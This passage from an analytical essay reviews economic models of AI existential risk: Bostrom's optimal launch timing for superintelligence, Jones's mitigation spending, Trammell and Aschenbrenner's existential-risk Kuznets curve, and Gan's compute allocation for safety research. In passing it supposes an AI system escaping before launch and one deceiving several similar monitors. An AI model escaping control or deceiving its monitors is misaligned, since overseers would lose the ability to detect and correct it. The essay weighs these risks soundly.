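The 2.5 percent death rate is too high for judging short delays. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same chance of dying each year regardless of age, so an average of 40 years left means one person in 40 dies every year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population. At that rate, p* drops to about 6 percent, and the best wait when the risk starts at 20 percent grows from eight months to about 11 years. The wait should be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages. The correction greatly weakens the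 case for launching within months, but not the case for launching eventually.

Bostrom's other refinements can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In the same case, with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, a 3 percent discount rate lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If people then value each additional year of life somewhat less than the one before, the wait goes back up to 1.1 years.

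### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress once superintelligence is ready to launch, followed soon by a slowdown as researchers solve the easier problems. Before superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it is ready, they can examine the real system under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work.

In one of his examples, the system will be ready in five years, and the risk from launching it falls by 10 percent a year until then. Once the system is ready, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 0.3 years, 25 percent for the following year, and 10 percent after that. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it is about 30 percent when the system is ready and 15 percent 1.3 years later. The planner should launch at that point, because the slower progress that follows no longer makes up for the deaths and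 the delay.

If the planner could also speed up development, the best plan in this example would be to skip the five years and then pause for about four years with the finished system. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Pausing late gives researchers the extra time when they can achieve the most, rather than earlier, when progress is slow.

This relies on two assumptions. The first is that the burst of safety progress is just as large when developers have rushed, even though they may then understand the system less well. The second is that the finished system poses no threat to humanity until someone launches it, which would not be true if it could escape or be stolen. Bostrom considers a more dangerous world during the pause, but only by doubling the ordinary death rate, which leaves the 1.3-year pause unchanged.

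Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is and tests it repeatedly. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. In the same example, with the initial risk now uncertain, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results. He warns that a badly run pause could move the work to less careful developers or turn into a permanent ban.

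### What growth changes

Suppose everyone loses one year of life if society holds back. With θ = 2, doubling consumption from today's American level raises the dollar cost of that lost year from $240,000 to just over $1 million a person, so the cost more than doubles relative to consumption. This doesn't make the richer society more willing to gamble, because the years it would lose to extinction have risen in value just as much.

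Higher income still reduces the acceptable risk, because the consumption gains matter less as people get richer. The next table applies Jones's model with θ = 2 to societies at different starting levels of consumption, where 1 is today's American average.

| Consumption | Largest risk worth taking, faster growth only | Largest risk worth taking, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
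| 0.5 | 10% | 33% |
| 1 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 27% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 25% |

If AI would halve the death rate, the acceptable risk never falls below 25 percent, however rich people become, because longer life alone justifies that much risk. A richer society therefore becomes only slightly more cautious. Without medical benefits, the acceptable risk would approach zero as people grew richer.

Growth usually improves health as well, so AI can improve it less. If the society with ten times today's consumption had already cut its death rate to 0.5 percent, and AI would halve it again, the acceptable risk would be 17 percent instead of 25 percent.

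In Bostrom's model, longer lives affect when to launch much more than whether to launch. If people had 80 years left instead of 40, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching would fall only from 97 to 94 percent. But if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, the best wait would rise from eight months to 6.6 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to 10 percent. Both waits are probably too short because they use his constant death rate, but the comparison shows how much smaller the loss from delay becomes when fewer people die during it.

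Medical advances that don't require superintelligence could further reduce the years of life lost by waiting for it. Bostrom imagines that treatments are on course to slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now. A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom never estimates how likely such treatments are, although they would change his conclusions considerably. Bostrom replies that progress has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Rich societies also spend more on health, so growth could itself help bring about these treatments.

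The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, but the gap in average years remaining is considerably narrower because poorer populations are younger. Years remaining also vary within each country, depending on age and illness. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, someone with ten years left gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 48 percent, while someone with 80 years left should wait until the risk falls to 10 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since poor and sick people have less to lose and less time to wait. That holds only if they would receive the treatments, because otherwise they would bear the risk without gaining any years of life.

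### Future generations, preferences and consent

Bostrom's calculation covers only people already alive. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might live in the future, for later work. He notes he found in earlier research that even very long delays can be worthwhile on that view if they reduce existential risk. He also sets aside questions he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

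Jones's planner accepts large risks even though it counts future people, because the alternative in his model is to give up AI forever, and with it the longer lives of every later generation. If superintelligence were instead delayed by ten years, people born centuries from now would lose little, whereas they would never exist if it caused extinction. Another commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long the wait would be if people alive today were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years and the risk at launch falls to about 6 percent. People alive today could still expect about 1,000 years of life.

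In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises the narrow focus on how long and how well existing people live, because people also care about their descendants and the survival of humanity. Bostrom expects concern for relatives to roughly cancel out, since grandparents may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while younger people may want an earlier launch for their parents' sake. Häggström points out that this covers only relatives who are already alive. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

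The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit makes a related objection in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Heart patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, he says, but in Bostrom's models a planner in effect decides for the patient. Bostrom answers that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it. Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for never mentioning consent.

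Häggström and Kulveit both expect readers to take the paper as a case for speeding up, despite its disclaimers. Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, provides some evidence for this. The summary of the paper in Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 445*, is headed "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Bostrom concedes to Kulveit that such readings are plausible. He says the focus on existing people is one component of a fuller moral view, and that he would not endorse it as the whole.

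Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets p stand for the fraction of people who die. The formula then gives the same answer for a 97 percent chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the other 3 percent living for 1,400 years. The commenter who noticed this thinks almost everyone would find the second option abhorrent. Yet the first is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about the future, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

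Bostrom replies that the formula shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it omits. He adds that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The commenter answers that the later models have the same problem. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, launching at the best time still leaves a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

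The first part of Bostrom's reply is fair, but a formula that adds up individual life expectancies leaves out what is distinctive about extinction. One difference, explained in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), is that people who care about their families can partly offset the risk of their own death by having children, but not the risk of a disaster that kills everyone. Jones's model has the same limitation, so the risks his planner accepts may be too high.

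## What a given reduction in risk costs as resources grow

A society can also spend money to make AI safer. If a given level of protection costs a fixed sum, a richer society can pay for it with a smaller share of its income. If it takes a fixed share of the workforce, growth doesn't make it easier to provide. If AI becomes more dangerous as it advances, the share of resources needed can grow. Economists have built models on each of these assumptions, but nobody has the data to show which one fits AI.

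### Safety that costs a fixed sum

In his 2025 paper, Jones assumes that the risk depends on the total amount of money spent on safety before the danger arrives. Writing m for that total,

risk(m) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × exp(−κm)

Here δ₀ is the one-off probability, not a yearly rate, of extinction if nobody spends anything on mitigation. φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, and κ measures how effective the spending is. Jones's main case sets δ₀ at 1 percent and φ at one half, so spending can push the risk towards 0.5 percent but never below it. To set κ in the main case, he assumes that spending a full year's income on safety would eliminate half of the removable risk. He has no measurement to support this figure, so he also tries values from almost nothing to 99 percent.

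Halving the removable risk today costs a year's income spread over a decade, or 10 percent of income each year. This lowers the total risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. If κ stays the same, the same sum is 5 percent of annual income if income doubles and 1 percent if it rises tenfold.

| Removable risk eliminated | Risk left | Yearly cost at today's income | After income doubles | After income grows tenfold |
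|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.75% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Three-quarters | 0.63% | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Seven-eighths | 0.56% | 30% | 15% | 3% |

Each step down the table costs another year of today's income and removes half as much risk as the step before. A rich society faces the same diminishing returns but can afford to go further down the table. If a year's income removed a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the first row would cost 31 percent of income today and 3.1 percent after tenfold growth. So κ greatly affects the share of income required, but not how fast that share falls as income grows.

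Population growth helps in the same way, because in Jones's model the risk depends on total mitigation spending. With twice as many people, each twice as rich, halving the removable risk would take only 2.5 percent of income. This assumption suits protection that people pay for once and then share. A reliable test for hidden goals in an AI system, for example, would cost no more to discover in a large economy than in a small one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which lowers the risk from biological experiments by the same proportion however many are under way. They contrast this with safety equipment that every laboratory must have, which takes up a constant share of income if the number of laboratories grows in line with income.

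The figures of 5 and 1 percent also assume that society gets rich before the danger arrives. At 2 percent growth a year, income takes 35 years to double and 116 years to grow tenfold, whereas Jones considers dangers that arrive in 5 to 20 years. At 10 percent growth, income doubles in about 7 years and grows tenfold in about 24. But growth that fast would probably come from AI, and an AI capable of producing it would very likely be more dangerous than today's.

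Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises a different doubt about what the money would buy in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025). The costs of prevention were well defined in the Covid-19 pandemic, which Jones uses as a comparison. Lashkari suggests that the nature of the investment is less clear for AI, and that most of the mitigation proposals he looked at would also affect how AI develops. Where they slow it down, the lost benefits may well grow with income. Suppose a measure costs 10 percent of income today, half in direct spending that stays fixed and half in lost output that is always 5 percent of income. After income grows tenfold, the measure would still cost 5.5 percent of income, rather than the 1 percent it would cost if the whole amount were fixed.

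### Safety that takes a fixed share of the workforce

Suppose that keeping AI safe takes 2 percent of all workers, who test new systems, monitor them in use and inspect data centres. If output per worker quadruples and wages rise with it, employers must pay these people four times as much, or they will leave for other jobs. Safety spending then quadruples along with income, so it takes up the same share of income as before. Teaching and nursing stay expensive in rich countries for the same reason. The share spent on safety could still fall if AI reduced the share of income that goes to wages, or if AI took over part of the safety work.

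A constant share of workers does not guarantee a constant level of risk, however. Aschenbrenner worked out what would happen in the 2019 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. He divides workers and scientists in fixed proportions between ordinary goods and safety goods, such as secure locks on nuclear weapons and equipment that keeps engineered germs inside a laboratory. The hazard is proportional to

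C^ε / H^β

where C is total consumption and H is the total output of safety goods. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety goods lower it.

With fixed proportions, C and H eventually grow at the same rate. The hazard then falls towards zero if β is larger than ε, even though the share of people working on safety never changes, and rises without limit if ε is larger. If total output grows at 3 percent a year and the exponents differ by 0.5, the hazard halves or doubles about every 46 years.

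The hazard stays constant only if the exponents are exactly equal. Aschenbrenner points out that earlier economic work on catastrophes implicitly assumed this special case, because it set, for each possible catastrophe, a fixed, permanent tax on consumption that would avert it. The same objection applies to a rule such as "2 percent of workers forever", which provides the same safety each year only if those workers' effectiveness grows exactly as fast as the danger.

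### Danger that grows with technology

In the later versions of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner drop the separate safety industry and let society lower the hazard by giving up part of the consumption that its technology makes possible. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out this change. With s for the share given up, the new hazard function is

δ = δ̄ × A^a × (1 − s)^b

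A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume, and δ̄ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent a (not AI investment here) measures how much more dangerous the world becomes as technology advances. The exponent b measures how much the hazard falls when people give up consumption. Actual consumption is A × (1 − s).

If a = 1 and b = 2, a fourfold advance in technology raises the hazard fourfold when people give up nothing. To return the hazard to its original level, (1 − s)² must equal one quarter, so people must give up half of what they could consume. They still consume twice as much as before, because what they could consume has risen fourfold.

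| Technology | Share given up to keep the hazard constant | Actual consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 29% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 68% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 |

People keep getting richer even as the share of income spent on safety climbs towards 100 percent, so the rising share can sound more alarming than it is. The table shows only the cost of keeping the hazard constant, and a planner might prefer to let the hazard rise for a while and pay for safety later.

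The cost depends heavily on how fast the hazard grows with technology. Under one of the assumptions that Growiec and Prettner regard as more conservative, the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount. If each doubling of technology similarly added an amount equal to the original hazard, keeping the hazard constant would take 52 percent of potential consumption after a tenfold advance and 64 percent after a hundredfold one, compared with 68 and 90 percent in the table.

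Trammell and Aschenbrenner require b to be larger than a. To see why, replace 1 − s with C/A, where C is actual consumption:

δ = δ̄ × A^(a − b) × C^b

If consumption stays fixed while technology advances, so that all the gains go into safety, the hazard falls only if b is larger than a. If the two are equal, the gains from new technology are just enough to offset its dangers, and people can never consume more without running a higher hazard. If a is larger, they can keep the hazard constant only by becoming poorer. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, a fourfold increase in technology raises the hazard sixteenfold. To undo this, people must give up fifteen-sixteenths of what they could now consume, which leaves them with a quarter of their original consumption.

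If b is not larger than a, society can drive the hazard towards zero only by letting consumption fall towards zero too, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner also count as the destruction of civilisation. They have no evidence that b is larger than a for AI, but they assume it because otherwise changing the speed of growth would not affect whether a catastrophe eventually happens.

They also assume that b is above 1, so the first sacrifices of consumption reduce the hazard most. With b = 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption cuts the hazard by 19 percent of its unprotected level. Raising the share given up from five-tenths to six-tenths cuts it by only 9 percent of that level.

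New technology can also make the world safer directly, for example through better vaccines or faster detection of new diseases. The 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper treats these technologies as a separate reason why growth can lower risk, alongside richer people's greater willingness to pay for safety. They make safety cheaper. With enough of them, the hazard could fall as technology advanced even if people gave up nothing for safety.

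### Halving the risk or holding it at a fixed level

If technology grows more dangerous, whether safety gets cheaper depends on which reduction in risk people have in mind. The next table uses the same function, with a = 1 and b = 2. It starts from an unprotected hazard of 0.1 percent a year, roughly the present level in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. Each entry is the share of potential consumption that people must give up.

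| Goal | Today's technology | Fourfold technology | Tenfold technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the hazard by half | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| Cut the hazard by 0.05 percentage points | 29% | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| Bring the hazard down to 0.05% a year | 29% | 65% | 78% |

Today the unprotected hazard is 0.1 percent a year, so halving it, cutting it by 0.05 percentage points and bringing it down to 0.05 percent are the same goal. When technology has grown tenfold, the unprotected hazard is 1 percent a year. Cutting it by 0.05 percentage points is then cheap, but leaves a hazard of 0.95 percent, nearly ten times today's. Bringing it down to 0.05 percent means removing 95 percent of it.

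Long-run survival depends more on the hazard that remains than on the amount removed. The cost of the same reduction in risk can fall from 29 percent of a society's income to 2.5 percent even as the society comes to face far more danger. In Jones's function the three goals never diverge in this way, because δ₀ stays the same however rich the society becomes.

### A laboratory with growing compute

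Li Gan uses a model of a single AI company to study similar questions about compute, a resource that grows much faster than national income. Compute means specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The company divides it among serving customers, capability research (which makes its AI more powerful) and safety research. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months. The full-speed path takes 18 months and carries the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. On that path, the company gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

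Capability research speeds up as total compute grows, even if its share of compute stays the same. Monthly progress in safety research, however, depends on the share of compute it receives, not the amount. Growth alone therefore does not reduce the share of the company's resources needed for safety research, or for safety work that takes a fixed share of the workforce.

Even devoting a very large share of compute to safety speeds up learning only moderately. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a company learns something just from studying the systems it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Raising that share from 5 to 100 percent, a 20-fold increase, therefore multiplies learning by only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.7.

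A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026), mentions two examples that show how much it matters whether a company promises a share or a fixed amount. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a sum that would grow with the budgets. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. If compute doubles every six months, 20 percent of the original stock is only 5 percent of the total after one year and just over 1 percent after two.

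### Starting late with more compute

In this model, growth doesn't make safety research easier, but it greatly reduces the share of compute needed for capability research, which frees compute for safety. Suppose the company starts with 1 unit of compute and would use half a unit for capability research at full speed. If it waits a year before resuming development, it has 4 units, and the same half unit is only one eighth of the total. Six months into development, the full-speed company would have had 2 units and used 1 for capability research. The company that waited has 8 units at that stage and again needs only one eighth. It can therefore follow the same path of development as the full-speed company, one year behind.

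Gan calls this a replay. In the policy he studies most closely, the company spends the first year using all its compute for safety research. It then replays the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute and uses the rest for safety research until it finishes in month 30. The savings come entirely from the growth of compute. The company would need a quarter of the total for the replay if compute doubled once a year, about 35 percent if it doubled every two years, and half if it didn't grow.

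The policy must keep the monthly hazard at or below about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and it must not delay any advance by more than a year, because a rival might overtake the company. Gan shows that the policy can do both as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as his scenario assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, the chance is 2 percent.

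Comparing 8 percent with 75 percent slightly understates the policy's effect, because the 75 percent figure is based on the higher productivity of safety research. If safety research were less productive, development at full speed would be even more dangerous.

### What customers give up

Under this policy customers receive nothing for 30 months, then the same service they would have had without it. They lose all the value of the company's services over the first two years but only 13 percent over five years, because compute and the quality of AI grow so fast that most of the value arrives late. At full speed, customers would get more than thirteen times as much value in five years as in the first two.

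This makes the loss very sensitive to how long development takes. If the full-speed path lasted 36 months instead of 18, customers would get nothing until month 48, and the five-year loss would rise from 13 to 43 percent. Gan also leaves the chance of survival out of the calculation. The 13 percent figure compares the services of two companies that both keep control of their AI, although the full-speed company has only a one-in-four chance of doing so.

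The company can serve customers better if safety research is fully as productive as Gan assumes. The lowest-cost policy of this type then devotes the first 7.5 months to safety research, and afterwards allocates 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Its five-year cost is 4.1 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. The cost of the guarantee falls by more than two-thirds if the regulator can be sure of this productivity.

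A company probably couldn't pay for the more drastic policy by itself. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months whatever the company does, so it grows 32-fold over the 30 months in which the company has no customers. A real company would lose the revenue that buys much of its new compute. Unless investors or a government made up the difference, compute would grow more slowly and the replay would take a larger share of it.

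In the companion paper, Gan looks at smaller sacrifices. Suppose customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months of development, or about two months of average service. If the company moves the compute behind those services to safety research without slowing development, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. In a version where the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent.

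In Gan's model, the company should give safety research more compute relative to customers early in development than later. One percentage point of compute produces the same amount of safety learning a year into development as at the start, but total compute has quadrupled by then. Taking that point from customers therefore deprives them of about twice as much in services, even before counting the better quality of later AI. What researchers learn early also protects more of the remaining development. Growth models in which richer societies shift resources towards safety imply the opposite. One reason is that safety work in those models benefits from the growing amount of resources, while in Gan's model only the share counts. Another is that the danger in Gan's model ends when development does.

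Taking compute from capability research instead makes customers wait longer for better AI, and it delays the day when development ends and the company can give them its research compute. In Gan's main case, taking compute from customers does less harm if the end of development would raise the value of their services by more than 34 percent. Otherwise capability research should contribute too. The more compute the company moves to safety, the stronger the case for slowing capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more when they have less compute left. Gan also cites the 2026 accounts of one leading laboratory, which spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers. With that split, taking compute from capability research would do less harm even if customers could later use all the compute it released.

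### The unmeasured productivity of safety research

All these results depend on how much a month of safety research lowers the danger, which, as Gan says, nobody has measured. He assumes that a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. He gets this figure by comparing two of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that the chance is 75 percent at full speed and that it would be about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. Gan treats the second case as equivalent to a one-year pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to explain the difference. The scenario is therefore not evidence that safety research works, because the forecasters' belief that it does is already built into the numbers.

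Gan's assumption about the productivity of safety research leaves only a moderate margin for error. The final hazard starts at 57 times the cap, so the company must halve it almost six times. With all its compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes about 17 months. The company has 30 months at most. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can stay within both the cap on the hazard and the one-year limit on delay. Between 57 and 69 percent, he has neither found a policy that works nor proved that none exists.

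If safety research achieved nothing, spending more on it would waste money, and some safety policies would do harm. One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Gan models a version that leaves 7.7 percent for capability research and lengthens development from 18 to 30 months. If the safety research is useless, this plan raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development adds state risk. Moving compute from customers to safety research without slowing development would then leave the danger unchanged, but customers would lose the services that compute provided.

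Gan's main case also assumes that what researchers learn from early systems keeps protecting people from much stronger ones. He tries a version in which half of that knowledge stops being useful by the end of development. In that version, a year of research at the start, followed by the replay, could keep the hazard below the cap only if safety research were more productive than his scenario assumes.

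## How much a richer society chooses to give up for safety

Growth changes both the cost of safety and how much of it people want. Richer people value survival more relative to consumption, so the mitigation share, s, can rise with income even if the burden of safety doesn't. Economists have used growth models, beginning with Jones's 2016 paper, to work out how far s should rise and whether that is enough for civilisation to survive.

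### From stopping growth to paying for safety

Jones begins *Life and Growth* by treating technological progress as Russian roulette, in which each advance raises consumption but could kill everyone. Suppose that improving technology by 1 percent carries a π percent chance of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if θ is above 1, the planner stops advancing technology once a year of life is worth 1/π years of consumption, or ten years if π is 0.1. This is an early form of the stopping rule in *The A.I. Dilemma*. A richer model in *Life and Growth* lets inventors also work on technologies that save lives. In that model, the rising value of life draws more money into health care and more research into medicine.

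Aschenbrenner applied this second idea to existential risk. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes his 2020 model and Jones's together because inventors in both can choose between conventional and safety technology. In Aschenbrenner's model, however, a larger economy is also more dangerous, other things equal, so the planner moves workers and scientists into safety as society gets richer, until almost everyone works there.

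Aschenbrenner found that, with moderate parameters, existential risk first rises and then falls. This path is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution increases as a country industrialises and decreases once its people are rich enough to pay for clean air. He suggested that we could be living in a "time of perils", when technology is advanced enough to destroy us but we are still too poor to choose to spend enough on safety.

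The result depends on the catastrophe being total. If a disaster would instead cut everyone's consumption by a fifth, then with the usual utility functions, rich and poor would give up the same share of income to prevent it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this is why earlier work on such disasters found no effect of wealth. Extinction, by contrast, takes away people's whole future, which is worth more years of consumption to the rich than to the poor.

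### The planner's problem

In the December 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, technology improves at a constant rate, g, and the planner chooses s. With actual consumption C = A(1 − s) and the same hazard function as before, δ̄ × A^a × (1 − s)^b, the planner maximises

∫ exp(−ρt) × S(t) × u(C(t)) dt

where S(t) is the chance that civilisation has survived to time t and ρ is the discount rate. Let V stand for the value of the future, meaning all the discounted wellbeing that people can expect from now on, given that they have survived so far.

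Giving up a little more consumption lowers wellbeing today and makes it more likely that people will enjoy V. The planner keeps giving up more until the two effects balance:

C × u′(C) = b × δ × V

The left side is the wellbeing lost per proportional cut in consumption. The right side reflects that cutting consumption by 1 percent lowers the hazard by about b percent, and that the remaining hazard puts all of V at risk.

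When technology is primitive, the left side is larger even if s is zero. People are poor, so consumption matters a lot to them, while the hazard is small and the future is worth comparatively little. So the planner gives up nothing, and the hazard grows at a × g a year. With a = 1 and 2 percent growth, it doubles every 35 years. But the right side grows faster than the left, and at some level of technology the two are equal. Beyond that threshold, the planner gives up a share of consumption that rises as technology advances.

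A planner who cares little about distant generations still reaches the threshold, but later, because a high discount rate lowers V.

### Why the dividing line is θ = 1

Past the threshold, the balance between consumption and safety determines the hazard. With constant curvature, C × u′(C) equals C^(1−θ), so

δ = C^(1−θ) / (b × V)

If θ is above 1, the numerator of this fraction shrinks as consumption grows, while V levels off because wellbeing has a ceiling. The hazard therefore falls exponentially, so its total over all future time is finite and civilisation has a chance of lasting.

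If θ is below 1, wellbeing has no upper limit. The numerator grows and V eventually grows at the same rate, so the hazard settles at a constant level above zero and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

At exactly 1, the numerator stays constant while V grows linearly, so the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t. This is slightly too slow to keep the chance of long-run survival from falling towards zero. With the parameters in the table below, the hazard eventually approaches 1/t a year, so a civilisation alive in year 1,000 has an even chance of reaching year 2,000 and, if it does, an even chance of reaching year 4,000.

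The table gives the long-run rates for 2 percent growth, a 2 percent discount rate, a = 1 and b = 2.

| θ | Share of potential consumption kept | Actual consumption | Hazard | Can civilisation last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls 1% a year | grows 1% a year | settles at 0.5% a year | No |
| 1 | falls 1% a year | grows 1% a year | falls in proportion to 1/t | No |
| 1.5 | falls 1.2% a year | grows 0.8% a year | falls 0.4% a year | Yes |
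| 2 | falls 1.3% a year | grows 0.7% a year | falls 0.7% a year | Yes |

The mitigation share climbs towards 100 percent in every row. A society can spend an ever larger part of its income on safety and still be certain to destroy itself, because it also keeps adopting more dangerous technology. Its survival depends on how fast the hazard falls, which cannot be determined from s alone.

The favourable result requires θ to stay above 1 at incomes many times higher than today's. If θ fell below 1 for very rich people, the result could disappear.

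### The simulated path

In their simulation, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set θ to 1.5 and both growth and the discount rate to 2 percent. The simulation can be read as starting in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so the present is its 75th year. The annual hazard in that year is about 0.1 percent, a figure they take from the *Stern Review*, a British government report on the economics of climate change. In the simulation, civilisation has about a 65 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe from the present onward.

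Their parameters imply the following path, with today's consumption set at 1.

| Years from now | Potential consumption | Share given up | Actual consumption | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0% | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 100 | 7.4 | 61% | 2.9 | 0.12% |
| 200 | 55 | 89% | 6.3 | 0.08% |
| 300 | 403 | 97% | 14 | 0.05% |

The hazard peaks in about 25 years, when the planner first gives up consumption for safety, and takes roughly another century to fall back to today's level, so the "time of perils" is long. The chance of catastrophe is about 14 percent over the next hundred years. Around two-thirds of the total hazard comes after that, while people are already giving up most of what they could consume.

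Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose a and b partly so that the peak would show up clearly on a graph, so the table is not advice to spend nothing for 25 years. In an appendix, they try to estimate b from the work of Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who judge that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 percent to 1.75 percent or less. That spending is 0.064 percent of world consumption and would reduce the risk by at least 5.4 percent in relative terms, which implies that b is at least 87 rather than 2.

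With b at 87 and everything else unchanged, the planner would already give up about 3.5 percent of consumption today and remove roughly 95 percent of the hazard. This stretches the estimate very far, because the spending is some 55 times what Shulman and Thornley had in mind and later measures would surely be less effective than the first. Still, it shows that the starting date depends almost entirely on how well the first safety measures work. The model supports the claim that s should rise much better than it supports any particular starting date.

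Trammell and Aschenbrenner are unhappy with the abrupt start. Over the last century, existential risk has arguably risen while spending to prevent it rose from almost nothing, and their main model doesn't allow both to happen at once. They fix this by assuming that the very first bit of spending is extremely effective. The planner then always gives up something, and s rises smoothly while the hazard is still rising, but the long-run rates don't change.

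Another version of the model has redundant safeguards. If each safeguard independently fails half the time, three of them let through one accident in eight, and ten let through about one in a thousand. Spending on safety is much more effective in this case. With θ at 1.5 and 2 percent growth, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent, and consumption growth approaches the full 2 percent instead of 0.8 percent. The share given up for safety still approaches 100 percent, but far more slowly. Safeguards for AI may not be independent, though, because a system that can deceive one monitor could probably deceive several similar ones.

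### Faster growth and state risk

If richer societies choose more safety, reaching that wealth sooner may reduce the total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin their argument for this with state risk. If the hazard is 0.1 percent a year while technology doubles, a doubling at 2 percent growth takes 35 years and adds 3.5 percentage points to the total hazard. At 4 percent growth, it takes 17 years and adds 1.7 points.

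Society has to pass through the same dangerous levels at either speed, and faster growth gets it through them in less time. Faster growth can still look dangerous to people living through it, because the yearly hazard rises sooner. Stopping growth is the worst choice in this model. To show why, Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly sending the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but after enough repetitions of the nuclear standoffs that followed, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

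The planner's choices strengthen the effect. Faster growth makes people willing to spend heavily on safety sooner. Expecting a richer future also raises V, so past the threshold, a planner who expects faster growth immediately gives up more for safety.

The benefit is modest in the simulation. If technology jumped ahead by ten years today, the yearly hazard would immediately rise by 22 percent, but the chance of long-run survival would increase by about 0.7 percentage points. Eliminating all existential risk for the next ten years would increase it by the same amount, because the jump skips those ten years and the risk they carry.

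A temporary boom followed by a return to the old path raises total risk if it happens before risk peaks, because it exposes people to more dangerous technology without bringing the safer future any closer. If catastrophe is otherwise certain, temporary acceleration doesn't help, but permanently faster growth may make survival possible.

The argument also requires safety to keep up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety improves only with the passage of time, however fast technology advances. The hazard is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time in years. If technology grows like the square root of time, the total hazard is finite. If it grows in proportion to time or faster, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Some protections against AI may also depend mainly on time. Negotiating a treaty or training a generation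 of inspectors takes years, and better chips do little to speed up either.

They also stress that the result covers only balanced accelerations, in which vaccines and the tools for engineering germs both arrive sooner. It doesn't show that speeding up AI alone would make the world safer. It also isn't an argument against regulation, since growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

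### Faster growth and transition risk

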